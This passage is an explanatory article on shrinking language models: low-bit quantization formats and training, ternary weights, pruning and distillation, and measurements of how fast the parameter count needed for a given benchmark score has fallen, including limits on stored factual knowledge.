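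Newer formats use still smaller groups. MXFP4, an open standard, shares an 8-bit scale among 32 weights, and Nvidia's NVFP4 shares one among 16. Including the scales, they use 4.25 and 4.50 bits per weight, respectively, according to *QATFactory* (2026). In both formats, a weight can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6 times its scale. These values are closest together near zero, where most weights lie.

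Rounding each weight to the nearest value is also not best for the network as a whole. GPTQ, a widely used method, runs sample text through the model and picks rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible, so an error in one weight can partly cancel an error in another.

### What fewer bits save

A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The last column of the table assumes a computer that reads 350 GB from memory per second and must read every parameter once for each token it generates.

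| Bits per weight | Values a weight can take | Memory | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 140 GB | 2.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 70 GB | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 35 GB | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 17.5 GB | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.75 GB | 40 |

Storing the scale factors raises the 4-bit figure to 37 GB in MXFP4 and 39 GB in NVFP4. The conversation takes additional memory because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token.

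The speeds apply when one user generates text on one machine, where reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. A data centre serving many users at once is limited more by arithmetic, and still needs about 2N operations per token. Fewer bits help there only if the chip can calculate in the smaller format. Nvidia's GB200 chips do 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, and its GB300 chips do it six times as fast, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

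A format that stores each weight separately needs at least 1 bit per weight, so quantization can shrink a 16-bit model by at most a factor of 16, or four halvings. A model that its developer releases at 4 bits has already used part of that saving and can shrink by at most another factor of four. Quantization doesn't change the number of parameters, so the saving doesn't appear in capability density or any other measure that counts parameters instead of gigabytes.

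### Nearly flat, then steep

Small rounding errors have random signs, so their direct effects on the loss mostly cancel. What remains depends on their squares:

extra loss ≈ ½ × Σ h_i × s_i² / 12

where h_i is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as weight i moves away from its trained value. Since s² quadruples with each bit removed, so does the extra loss. Suppose that rounding to 8 bits adds 0.0001 nats, too little to notice. Then 6 bits add 0.0016, 4 bits 0.026, 3 bits 0.10 and 2 bits 0.41, more than twice Chinchilla's combined penalty for limited size and limited data. A chart of loss against bits is therefore almost flat from 16 bits to about 5 and then bends sharply upward. (At 2 bits the errors are too large for the approximation, so the last number is only a rough guide.) Measured curves look similar. In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training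 Quantized Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy curves of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 16 and 8 bits lie on top of each other.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how the damage depends on training. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens in 16-bit precision, quantized each one, and fitted

extra loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P / c)

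where P is the number of bits after quantization and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. The last factor has the same exponential form as the quadrupling rule. Because a and b came out similar, the rest depends roughly on tokens per parameter. Overtrained models lose more, presumably because they have packed more information into each weight. For a small enough number of bits, the law even has a point past which more training makes the quantized model worse. Overtraining and quantization, the two cheapest ways to make a small model, would then work against each other.

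Later evidence has weakened this finding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, whose models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error from 4-bit rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens, and rose sharply only when the developers began to lower the learning rate near the end. The researchers also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and all had similar errors from rounding once the learning rate fell. They argue that Kumar and colleagues mistook an effect of the learning-rate schedule for an effect of data. Their analysis suggests that curvature explains the effect, because a model trained at a high learning rate settles where the loss surface is flatter, which makes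 h_i smaller.

The question is not fully settled. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that 4-bit error grows with the number of training tokens even when the model trains with rounding in place, though it shrinks as models get larger. But the 2024 worry that heavily trained models would become impossible to quantize now looks exaggerated. Developers can choose a gentler training schedule or average several versions of the weights, which also reduced the damage in models that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues examined.

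### Rounding during training

When rounding a finished model's weights reduces accuracy too much, a developer can train the model to work with rounded weights. In quantization-aware training, the model calculates with rounded weights while the training program keeps precise copies and applies the updates to those. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the learning signal, so the program leaves the rounding step out when it calculates the updates. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used this method late in training for the expert weights of its V4 models, rounding 32-bit copies to 4 bits and then converting the results to 8 bits for the arithmetic.

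For large open models, 4-bit weights quickly went from an optional extra to the normal release format. In July 2025 Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) offered a 4-bit version of Kimi K2 that took about 75% less memory than 16 bits would. Four months later Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, released K2 Thinking with its expert weights already at 4 bits, which roughly doubled generation speed, as InfoQ (2025) reported. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters with MXFP4 weights. If every weight were in that format, the model would take about 1.5 terabytes instead of 5.6 at 16 bits. The released model already has most of the available saving, so quantizing it further would gain little.

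Quantization-aware training makes the finished model cheaper but not its training, since the arithmetic still uses higher precision. To save training compute, the multiplications themselves must run in few bits, which means also rounding the signals that pass through the network. Kumar and colleagues modelled the cost as a loss of effective parameters. With everything at P bits,

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P / γ))³

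where γ is a fitted constant. Assuming that compute cost is proportional to P, they calculated that the best training precision is 7 to 8 bits whatever the budget, and that going below 4 would require models more than four times larger.

Nvidia has since pushed training down to 4 bits at full scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, next to a twin trained in 8 bits. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they scored 62.58% and 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on mathematics and about three points worse on coding, which Nvidia put down to noisy tests. Four techniques made this possible:

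- About 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in higher precision.
- A Hadamard transform, a kind of rotation, spreads outliers over their neighbours before rounding. It turns a single 7 among fifteen zeros into sixteen values of 1.75 or −1.75, and applying it to both sides of a multiplication leaves the exact result unchanged.
- Two-dimensional scaling gives each 16-by-16 block of weights a single scale. The forward pass multiplies along the rows of a weight matrix and the backward pass along its columns, so separate scales for each run of 16 weights would round the same weight in two different ways.
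- Stochastic rounding sends 0.3 to 0 seven times in ten and to 1 three times in ten, so that errors in the updates average out instead of piling up.

The 4-bit model's loss was still about 1.5% higher at the end of training. Under the Chinchilla law with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, this is equivalent to shrinking the model from 12 billion parameters to about 7 billion. Since 4-bit arithmetic runs two to three times as fast as 8-bit on these chips, a 12-billion-parameter model would take about as long to train in 4 bits as a 4- to 6-billion-parameter model in 8 bits. Training in 4 bits still comes out ahead, but by much less than the headline speeds suggest, and real training runs never reach those speeds. The nearly equal benchmark scores suggest that the conversion to parameters may overstate the effect of the higher loss.

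By June 2026 Nvidia had used the 4-bit NVFP4 format to train a model with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active) on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts the average loss gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training below 0.4%. The developers measured this by switching copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits and training them on another 74 billion tokens. The initial gap was no larger after 16 trillion tokens than after 5 trillion, which is further evidence that more data doesn't by itself make low precision more harmful. But the copies had done most of their training in 4 bits, so the gap from a model trained entirely in 16 bits may be wider.

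Training a model entirely in 4 bits can still fail. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. With every layer quantized, the best recipe broke down on the 8-billion model after 300 billion tokens, although a close variant had worked on smaller models in short runs. With the last 15% of layers in 16 bits, the recipe finished a trillion tokens with loss gaps of under 1.2% and 0.81%. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Claims for new low-bit methods therefore deserve little weight if they rest on short runs of small models.

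### Below four bits

Some models limit each weight to −1, 0 or +1, times a scale. In theory, such a ternary weight carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits. In practice, five weights fit in a byte, and because groups of 128 don't divide evenly by five, the usual format needs 1.625 bits per weight before scales. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 ternary models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and found that up to 51.5% of a model's weights were zero. They use one bit to mark whether a weight is zero and, if it isn't, a second bit for its sign, which reduces the sparsest model to 1.485 bits per weight.

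Ordinary rounding doesn't work at such low precision. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) stresses that different low-bit ranges need different rounding functions and training strategies, and that keeping a few important weights in higher precision limits the damage. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), a program for running a very large DeepSeek model on a laptop, similarly keeps the most sensitive layers in higher precision. To find them, its developers ran each layer with the original 4-bit experts and with more heavily compressed ones, then compared the outputs. They used 3 or 4 bits for the sensitive layers and 2 bits for parts of the others.

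PrismML, a vendor, makes the most striking accuracy claims. It reports that its ternary Bonsai 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters, fits in 5.95 GB instead of about 54 and keeps 98.2% of the 16-bit model's benchmark average. An earlier 27-billion-parameter model with only two values per weight takes 3.9 GB and keeps 89.5%, according to *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*. That percentage understates the loss in accuracy. When the average fell from about 85 to 76, the share of questions the model gets wrong rose by more than half, from about 15% to 24%. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits would also fit in 3.9 GB, so the compressed model is progress only if it also beats that one.

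### Cutting parts out of a model

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. It does little harm at first, but removing half the weights saves less than half the memory, because the computer must also record where the zeros are. In a 4-bit model with half its weights set to zero, storing one marker bit per weight plus 4 bits for each nonzero weight takes an average of 3 bits per weight, which saves 25%. The arithmetic gets faster only on chips that can skip scattered zeros.

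Structured pruning makes a network narrower by removing whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, or entire attention heads or experts. This leaves an ordinary, smaller network that runs fast on any chip. Developers can also make the network shallower by removing complete layers. This works because each layer adds a correction to a running signal, so the layers after the gap still receive input similar to what they received before. Either way, removing a large part of a model at once damages it badly, and the developer has to repair it with more training.

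Nvidia's Minitron recipe combines pruning with distillation. The developer scores the parts of a large model by importance, deletes the least important, and retrains the rest to match the original model's next-token probabilities. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes cutting a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion this way, with 40 times fewer training tokens than Nvidia's previous 8-billion model. The saving in compute is smaller, about 25-fold, because the original model must also process each token. The same project's 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, level with the 75.2 of Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The recipe reduced the compute needed to make a competitive small model, but it didn't give the model abilities that other training methods couldn't.

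*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) compares two ways of pruning Meta's Llama 3.1 from 8 to about 4 billion parameters: making its layers narrower and removing some of them. The narrower model was more accurate. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the Minitron recipe to a Polish model. It credits Minitron with compressing models two- to fourfold using less than 3% of the original training data, and with MMLU scores up to 16% higher than equally large models trained from scratch.

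Later versions make several sizes at once. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) describes a single training run of 110 billion tokens that turned a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model into a family whose smaller members are subsets of the largest model's weights. The developers report using 7 times fewer tokens than pruning and distilling each size in turn, and 360 times fewer than training from scratch. The 360-fold figure implies a baseline of about 40 trillion tokens and excludes the training of the original 12-billion-parameter model. *Star Elastic* (2026) uses the same approach to make nested models of 12, 23 and 30 billion parameters with 160 billion tokens. Together, the three models take up 58.9 GB, the same as the largest alone.

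Pruning thus mainly makes it cheaper for a company that already owns a large model to produce small ones. Its effect on the model size needed to reach a given score is less certain, because pruned models have to be compared with small models that other developers have trained for far longer.

### Steps in hardware, gradual gains in accuracy

Arithmetic speed has improved in steps because it depends on which formats a chip supports. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate in 6 bits, but no faster than in 8, so a developer who wants more speed has to use 4. The steps from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4 each halve the size and provide half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Each new format therefore shifts the level of the trend.

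Gradual adoption spreads these steps out over time. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues described frontier models as trained in 16 bits, with developers working to move to 8. A year later 8-bit training was common, and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model trained in 4 bits followed in mid-2026. Software can also give older chips part of the gain from lower precision. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained on Nvidia's previous generation of chips, which has no 4-bit arithmetic. They calculated in 8 bits but stored and sent intermediate results in 4.

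Accuracy at a fixed number of bits improves gradually. Agrusa and colleagues added four changes to Nvidia's 2025 recipe one at a time. Each helped a little, and together they narrowed the loss gap on the mixture-of-experts model by 0.36 percentage points. Memory use also falls fairly smoothly, because software can mix 2-, 3- and 4-bit layers in any proportion without needing a new chip. Moving from the 4-bit formats to ternary weights would cut memory use by another factor of about 2.6, which leaves room for roughly one more step as large as the last two, if accuracy holds.

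### Losses that an average hides

Researchers usually report compression results as averages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 4-bit version of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super keeps a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit version's scores over 36 benchmarks and serves 2.43 times as many tokens. Because the 99.62% is a median, it doesn't show how much the model lost on the lower half of the benchmarks.

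Compression puts rare facts and less common languages at particular risk. GPTQ protects a layer's output on sample text, and pruning keeps the parts that are most active on such text. If the sample is mostly English, an expert that responds mainly to Polish looks useless. The damage would barely show in the average loss. If a language makes up 0.5% of the test text and its loss rises by 10%, the average rises by about 0.05%. Lower precision doesn't always hurt multilingual performance, though. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored higher on multilingual tests after 4-bit training (80.2%) than after 8-bit training (77.9%). Retraining can also restore a language quickly if the text includes it. A 100-billion-token stage with a tenth of its text in Indian languages raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's scores by 5 to 10 points on five tests in those languages.

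Quantization harms long outputs more than short ones because small errors accumulate. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each thousand tokens it writes, and that quantization raises this to 1.2%. On a thousand-token answer, its success rate drops from 99% to 98.8%, which no benchmark would detect. Over 100,000 tokens, it drops from 37% to 30%. Moonshot said it trained K2 Thinking with rounding in place because of this kind of degradation in reasoning models.

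Retraining can itself make a model worse at handling long inputs. When Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on software tasks with texts of up to 256,000 tokens, its score on a test with a million tokens of input fell to 33.5. Training on another 9 billion tokens brought the score back to 81.0. Retraining a pruned model only on short texts carries the same risk. *Nemotron Elastic* reports that training on long texts was critical to preserving its smaller models' reasoning ability.

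## How fast the size needed for a given score has fallen

Overtraining, distillation and pruning all reduce the number of parameters a model needs for a given score. Their combined effect is hard to measure from a list of releases, because a new model rarely matches an old one's score exactly. In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University addressed this by comparing every model with a standard family of reference models. They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform as well, divided by the number the model has.

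Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025), reports that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025. This trend, which the team calls the densing law, implies that a model about one eleventh the size can match a given score a year later. Other records suggest that the size needed fell 4- to 12-fold a year on common benchmarks, but the size needed to recall rare facts has hardly fallen.

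### From a score to an effective size

The Tsinghua team trained small reference models and fitted two curves. One links size to loss:

L = a / N^α + b / D^β

This is the Chinchilla law without the constant E, and L is the loss on the benchmark's own test items, not on general text. The other curve links this loss to the benchmark score:

S = d + c / (1 + e^(γ × (L − m)))

Here d is roughly the score from guessing, d + c is the highest score the curve can reach, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and γ sets how steeply the score climbs as the loss falls. The team used models with 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters. It fitted the curve to those with fewer than 4 billion and checked that the curve predicted the scores of two much larger ones.

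Reading the curves in reverse converts a score into a model size. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model scores 62.5% on a test with four options per question. That score is halfway between the 25% expected from guessing and a perfect score, so the model's loss is m. If a reference model trained on a fixed amount of text needs 14 billion parameters to reach that loss, the 7-billion model has an effective size of 14 billion and a density of 2.

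Small errors in the estimated loss cause large errors in the effective size. Under the Chinchilla law with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling a 70-billion-parameter model lowers its loss by only 0.017 nats. An error that small in converting score to loss can therefore make a model look twice as dense as it is.

The team next took the highest density reached by each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

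ln(maximum density) = A × t + B

where t is the number of days since Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023. The first analysis, of 29 models, gave A ≈ 0.0073, or a doubling every 95 days, and the line accounted for 91% of the variation. A revision put the doubling time at about 3.3 months, and the journal version, with 51 models, at 3.5. The estimates have lengthened each time, which may mean that progress slowed a little, though the sets of models also differ.

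Llama 1 had a density below 0.1. Nineteen months later, in September 2024, two small models had densities of about 3, at least 30 times as high. These were Google's Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, which the Tsinghua team helped to develop. The densest model is usually not the most capable one. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was among the best open models of 2024, but smaller models had more capability per parameter.

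Compressing a model didn't usually raise its density. The team checked several models made by pruning or distilling a larger one, including Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter Minitron and two small Llama 3.2 models. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its larger original. The team suspects that the others had too little training after compression. The rise in density, at least up to 2024, must then have come mainly from better training of small models.

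### Other measurements of the same fall

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used a different method on a much larger collection, the results of more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score is its average over six benchmarks covering instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. For each date, Puri took all models above a given score and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. The fall happened before March 2025, when Hugging Face retired the leaderboard.

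A percentile can fall without any smaller model reaching the score. Suppose one 7-billion-parameter model and nine 70-billion ones pass the threshold, so the 25th percentile is 70 billion. If enthusiasts then upload ten slightly altered copies of the 7-billion model, the percentile drops to 7 billion. Open leaderboards fill up with such copies because anyone can fine-tune a small model at home. A single freak result affects a percentile less than it affects the smallest size on record, though.

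Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU with 70 billion parameters in 2022, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored above 60% with 3.8 billion in 2024. This is an 18-fold reduction in size, with a halving time of six months. A widely quoted comparison starts instead from Google's PaLM, which scored above 60% with 540 billion parameters in 2022. That gives a 142-fold reduction and a halving time of a little over three months, but PaLM is a poor starting point because the much smaller Chinchilla had already passed 60% shortly before PaLM appeared.

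| Measurement | Period | Total fall in size | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densing law, 51 open models | February 2023 to April 2025 | about 170-fold | 11-fold |
| Puri, average score of 35% | one year, ending by March 2025 | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| 60% on MMLU, starting from PaLM | 2022 to 2024 | 142-fold | 12-fold |
| 60% on MMLU, starting from Chinchilla | 2022 to 2024 | 18-fold | 4-fold |

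The first three rows agree well, but they are less independent than they look because all rely on public benchmarks that developers try to do well on. The yearly rates in the last two rows differ threefold only because they start from different models, so "several-fold a year" is a safer summary than "elevenfold".

The data in all four rows also end in early 2025 or earlier, and the Tsinghua fit hasn't been extended to the reasoning models that followed.

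### A line through record-setters

An R² of 91% doesn't establish that the exponential was steady, because a straight line fitted the quarterly readings of the invented staircase in the first section equally well. The densing law also uses only record-setting models, which are fewer than the 29 or 51 the team examined. With so few points, a line can fit two or three clusters of strong releases as easily as a steady sequence.

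Some evidence suggests that the rate has not been constant. When the Tsinghua team measured density on MMLU alone, going back to GPT-3, it doubled every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and every 95 days afterward. The team attributes the speedup to more investment and more open models. The speedup may also reflect MMLU's growing popularity, which gave developers a reason to train for the test.

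The record density can rise just because more models are released. Suppose the densities of new models typically vary by a factor of two around a constant average. The densest of ten such models will be about 2.9 times the average, and the densest of a hundred about 5.7 times. Ten times as many releases would then double the record with no improvement in the typical model. The densing law implies more than seven doublings over its 26 months, and this effect would account for only one, so it can't explain much of the trend.

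Contamination is harder to quantify. If test questions leak into the training data, a small model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, which raises its effective size. The Tsinghua team tried to limit this by leaving out models fine-tuned on human-written instructions, but admits that many developers mix similar material into pretraining. Puri notes that developers may have overfitted models to benchmarks. If these practices have become more common, both trends would be too steep.

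*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of contamination when it compared models released before and after the AIME 2025 mathematics problems became public in February 2025. If later models had memorised those problems, they should do better on them than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This comparison can't detect a model that has memorised both sets of problems.

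The choice of reference family affects both the measured densities and how fast they appear to grow. If every reference model were twice as efficient, all densities would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But the doubling time is proportional to α, the exponent in the first curve, which determines how quickly loss falls with size. If the true exponent were 0.30 and the team had used 0.35, they would estimate a doubling time of 3.5 months when the real one was 3.0. The risk of such an error is higher because the reference models are far smaller than many of the models they are compared with. In a 2026 blog post on this line of research, Benjamin and Lawrence object to the tiny in-house reference models and call the paper "very suspect".

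MMLU scores are also near the ceiling. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the estimated 89.8% for human experts, and that some benchmark trackers no longer count MMLU. A one-point difference in score changes the inferred loss much more near the top of the S-shaped curve than in the middle. If guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is 100%, the change is 2.6 times as large at 92% as at 62.5%. Densities calculated from strong recent models would therefore be very noisy unless the team switched to harder tests.

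### More text, or better use of it

Density accounts for a model's parameter count but not for how much it was trained, so training small models more heavily raises their density. Benjamin and Lawrence object to the whole measure for this reason. The Tsinghua team names more and better data as a main cause of the rise in density. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

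The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much the extra text contributed. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion lowers its loss by 0.043 nats. An 18-billion-parameter model would reach the same loss with 1.4 trillion tokens. The extra text thus makes the model 2.3 times denser, which is about a quarter of a 30-fold rise on a logarithmic scale. The rest would have to come from cleaner data, better methods, distillation and training for the tests. However, the law describes loss on ordinary text and may underestimate how much additional training improves benchmark scores.

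Zhang and colleagues found less improvement when they held training compute fixed instead of size. Using the same leaderboard as Puri, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the old boundary was within two percentage points of the expected share. They also tested about 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and the old boundary mostly held for those too. Newer models clearly exceeded it only on hard mathematics.

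If small models improved on those four benchmarks after mid-2024, the gains seem to have come mainly from using more training compute per parameter. This doesn't contradict the estimate for Llama, because Zhang and colleagues put everything released before July 2024 into one period, so their comparisons don't measure gains made before then. Their compute figures also leave out post-training and the training of any teacher, so they understate the compute used to train distilled models.

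Size is also an incomplete measure of how much compute a reasoning model uses. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes ten times as much text to reach an answer as a 70-billion-parameter model needs about as much compute. The Tsinghua team measured base models with simple prompts, where differences in output length hardly matter, and suggested that later work compare inference compute instead of parameters.

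### Facts take up space

A model that learns a better procedure for long division can use fewer parameters for it, because the same procedure works on any pair of numbers. But a fact such as the year a college was founded has to be stored. If all that is known is that the year was between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and picking out the right one takes about 9 bits, which better training can't reduce.

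Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, builds on this difference. Experiments that Li cites trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while a later estimate with another method gave 3.6. This gives a rough limit:

facts stored × bits per fact ≤ (2 to 4) × N

A 1-billion-parameter model could therefore hold at most 220 to 440 million founding years, even if it stored nothing else. Memorising every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, according to another estimate in Li's review.

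The limit also affects quantization. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 to 4 bits of knowledge, but a ternary weight can hold at most 1.585 bits. A model at full capacity would therefore lose facts if a developer converted it to ternary weights, whatever rounding method the developer used. It is not known whether real models are that full.

Li's test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model is unlikely to deduce. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata and are mostly about founding years and places, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. GPT-5 wrote another 401, most of them easy, and the rest were added by hand. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of obscurity. The fourth tier, for example, has questions that a 235-billion-parameter model answers and a 32-billion one doesn't, such as the founding year of Taiwan's National Pingtung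 University of Education (1940).

Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size alone explained 91% of the variation in accuracy, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. A model one-tenth the size scored 7 points lower on the easiest tier but 30 points lower on the fourth. So a small model sounds well informed about capital cities but makes mistakes about provincial colleges. Accuracy seems to depend more on how often text states the particular fact than on how famous the subject is. For well-known institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%.

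To test the densing law on facts, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

where β₁ came out at 0.149 when release dates were left out. If the density of factual knowledge also doubled every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size would improve each month as if log₁₀ N had grown by 0.301 / 3.5. That predicts a β₂ of 0.0129, or 15 percentage points a year. The measured value was 0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. At the measured rate, knowledge per parameter would take nearly three years to double, and at the top of the interval about 14 months. No improvement at all is also compatible with the data.

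Li fitted the same equation to scores that developers had published for other benchmarks. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

| Test | Number of models | Variation explained by size alone | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |

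The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster models of a fixed size have improved on it. On GPQA Diamond, they gained about 24 points a year. SimpleQA matters most here because Li didn't write it, though ten models is a very small sample. Developers choose which scores to publish and under what conditions. Newer models also usually write out long reasoning on GPQA Diamond, so part of the gain there comes from longer answers.

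Mixture-of-experts models follow the same pattern. Their total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in their knowledge, while their active parameter count explained 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence note that this gap is partly an artefact, because most of these models have a similar number of active parameters, between about 10 and 40 billion. They still conclude that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters knows about as much as an ordinary model of that size.

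### How far to trust the flat line

Li, the study's only author, works at a start-up called Pine AI. Under Li's direction, an AI coding agent planned the study, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. The first version attracted attention for estimating the sizes of closed models from their factual knowledge, and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that, contrary to the paper's description, it inflated small models' scores by raising negative scores to zero. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, such as those about researchers who share a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which they don't trust either. Li's revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

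The method is therefore too coarse to measure an individual model. Even for open models of known size, the estimate is off by a factor of more than two in 28% of cases. A trend over 100 models is much less affected by such errors, as long as they don't grow or shrink with the release date. To test the flat trend, Benjamin and Lawrence tried comparing models only within the same company and within the same family, leaving out reasoning modes and the models that Li had used to set the tiers, and scoring the answers with and without the floor at zero. The monthly change stayed within ±0.004, compared with the 0.0117 that the densing law predicted for that version of the data.

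The scores might still understate improvement, because newer models more often answer "I don't know" and Li's revised scoring gives that no more credit than a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, down from 72.6% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one hard tier it refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If open models also refuse more often than they used to, their knowledge has grown more than their scores. But the first version of the study subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which favors refusing over answering wrongly, and its trend was just as flat (−0.0010 a month).

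Benjamin and Lawrence accept Li's result but not the claim that it falsifies the densing law, because the law's creators never meant it to cover the recall of obscure facts. Their objection seems right, and Li's result shows that the law doesn't extend to this kind of performance.

A flat trend also doesn't prove that models have reached a storage limit. Developers have little commercial reason to teach a small model obscure facts, such as the founding years of provincial colleges, and many have used the additional training text for mathematics and code. A small model trained on far more repetitions of rare facts might beat Li's line without exceeding the limit of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The limit explains why knowledge can't keep doubling every few months, but until somebody trains such a model, we can't conclude that it's also the reason knowledge has hardly improved so far.

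### Ceilings that differ by task

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same contrast on two benchmarks from the Hugging Face leaderboard: the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, and MMLU-Pro. For each they fitted

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β × x + φ(t) + δ × g(t) + θ × x × g(t)

where q is the score that only 2% of models exceed, x is the logarithm of the number of parameters and t is the release date. The function φ is a smooth trend over time, and g switches from 0 to 1 late in the period. The effect of size is therefore β early on and β + θ later. The last two terms let the model tell apart a gain that every size shares and one that grows with size.

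| | MATH, hardest level | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upper boundary for 13-billion-parameter models, earliest date | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Upper boundary for 13-billion-parameter models, latest date | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Effect of size, early | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Effect of size, late | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The best 13-billion-parameter models went from solving almost none of the hard mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, they answered only about half of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size still limits performance on knowledge-heavy tasks.

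In the table, the effect of size grew on both tests and ended up larger in mathematics. Small models have still caught up in mathematics because the test has little room left above 94%, and a harder test would probably separate them from large models again. The early zero for MMLU-Pro is not evidence that size was unimportant, because with ten options per question a score of 0.15 is close to guessing, and a larger model that is also guessing scores no higher.

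Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, trained in 4 bits, scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, so 0.52 is not a hard ceiling either. The difference probably comes from the test procedure. The leaderboard takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it write anything first, while developers usually let the model write out steps before answering. The gap between small and large models' scores is therefore a better guide than the scores themselves.

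Zhang and colleagues' results in mathematics seem contradictory. Models of 13 billion parameters improved enormously, yet the boundary at fixed compute rose mainly for models trained with a lot of compute. Overtraining can explain both results. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as Chinchilla took, so a model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute. The gains went to small models that were trained for a long time, and there is little sign that those trained with little compute improved too.

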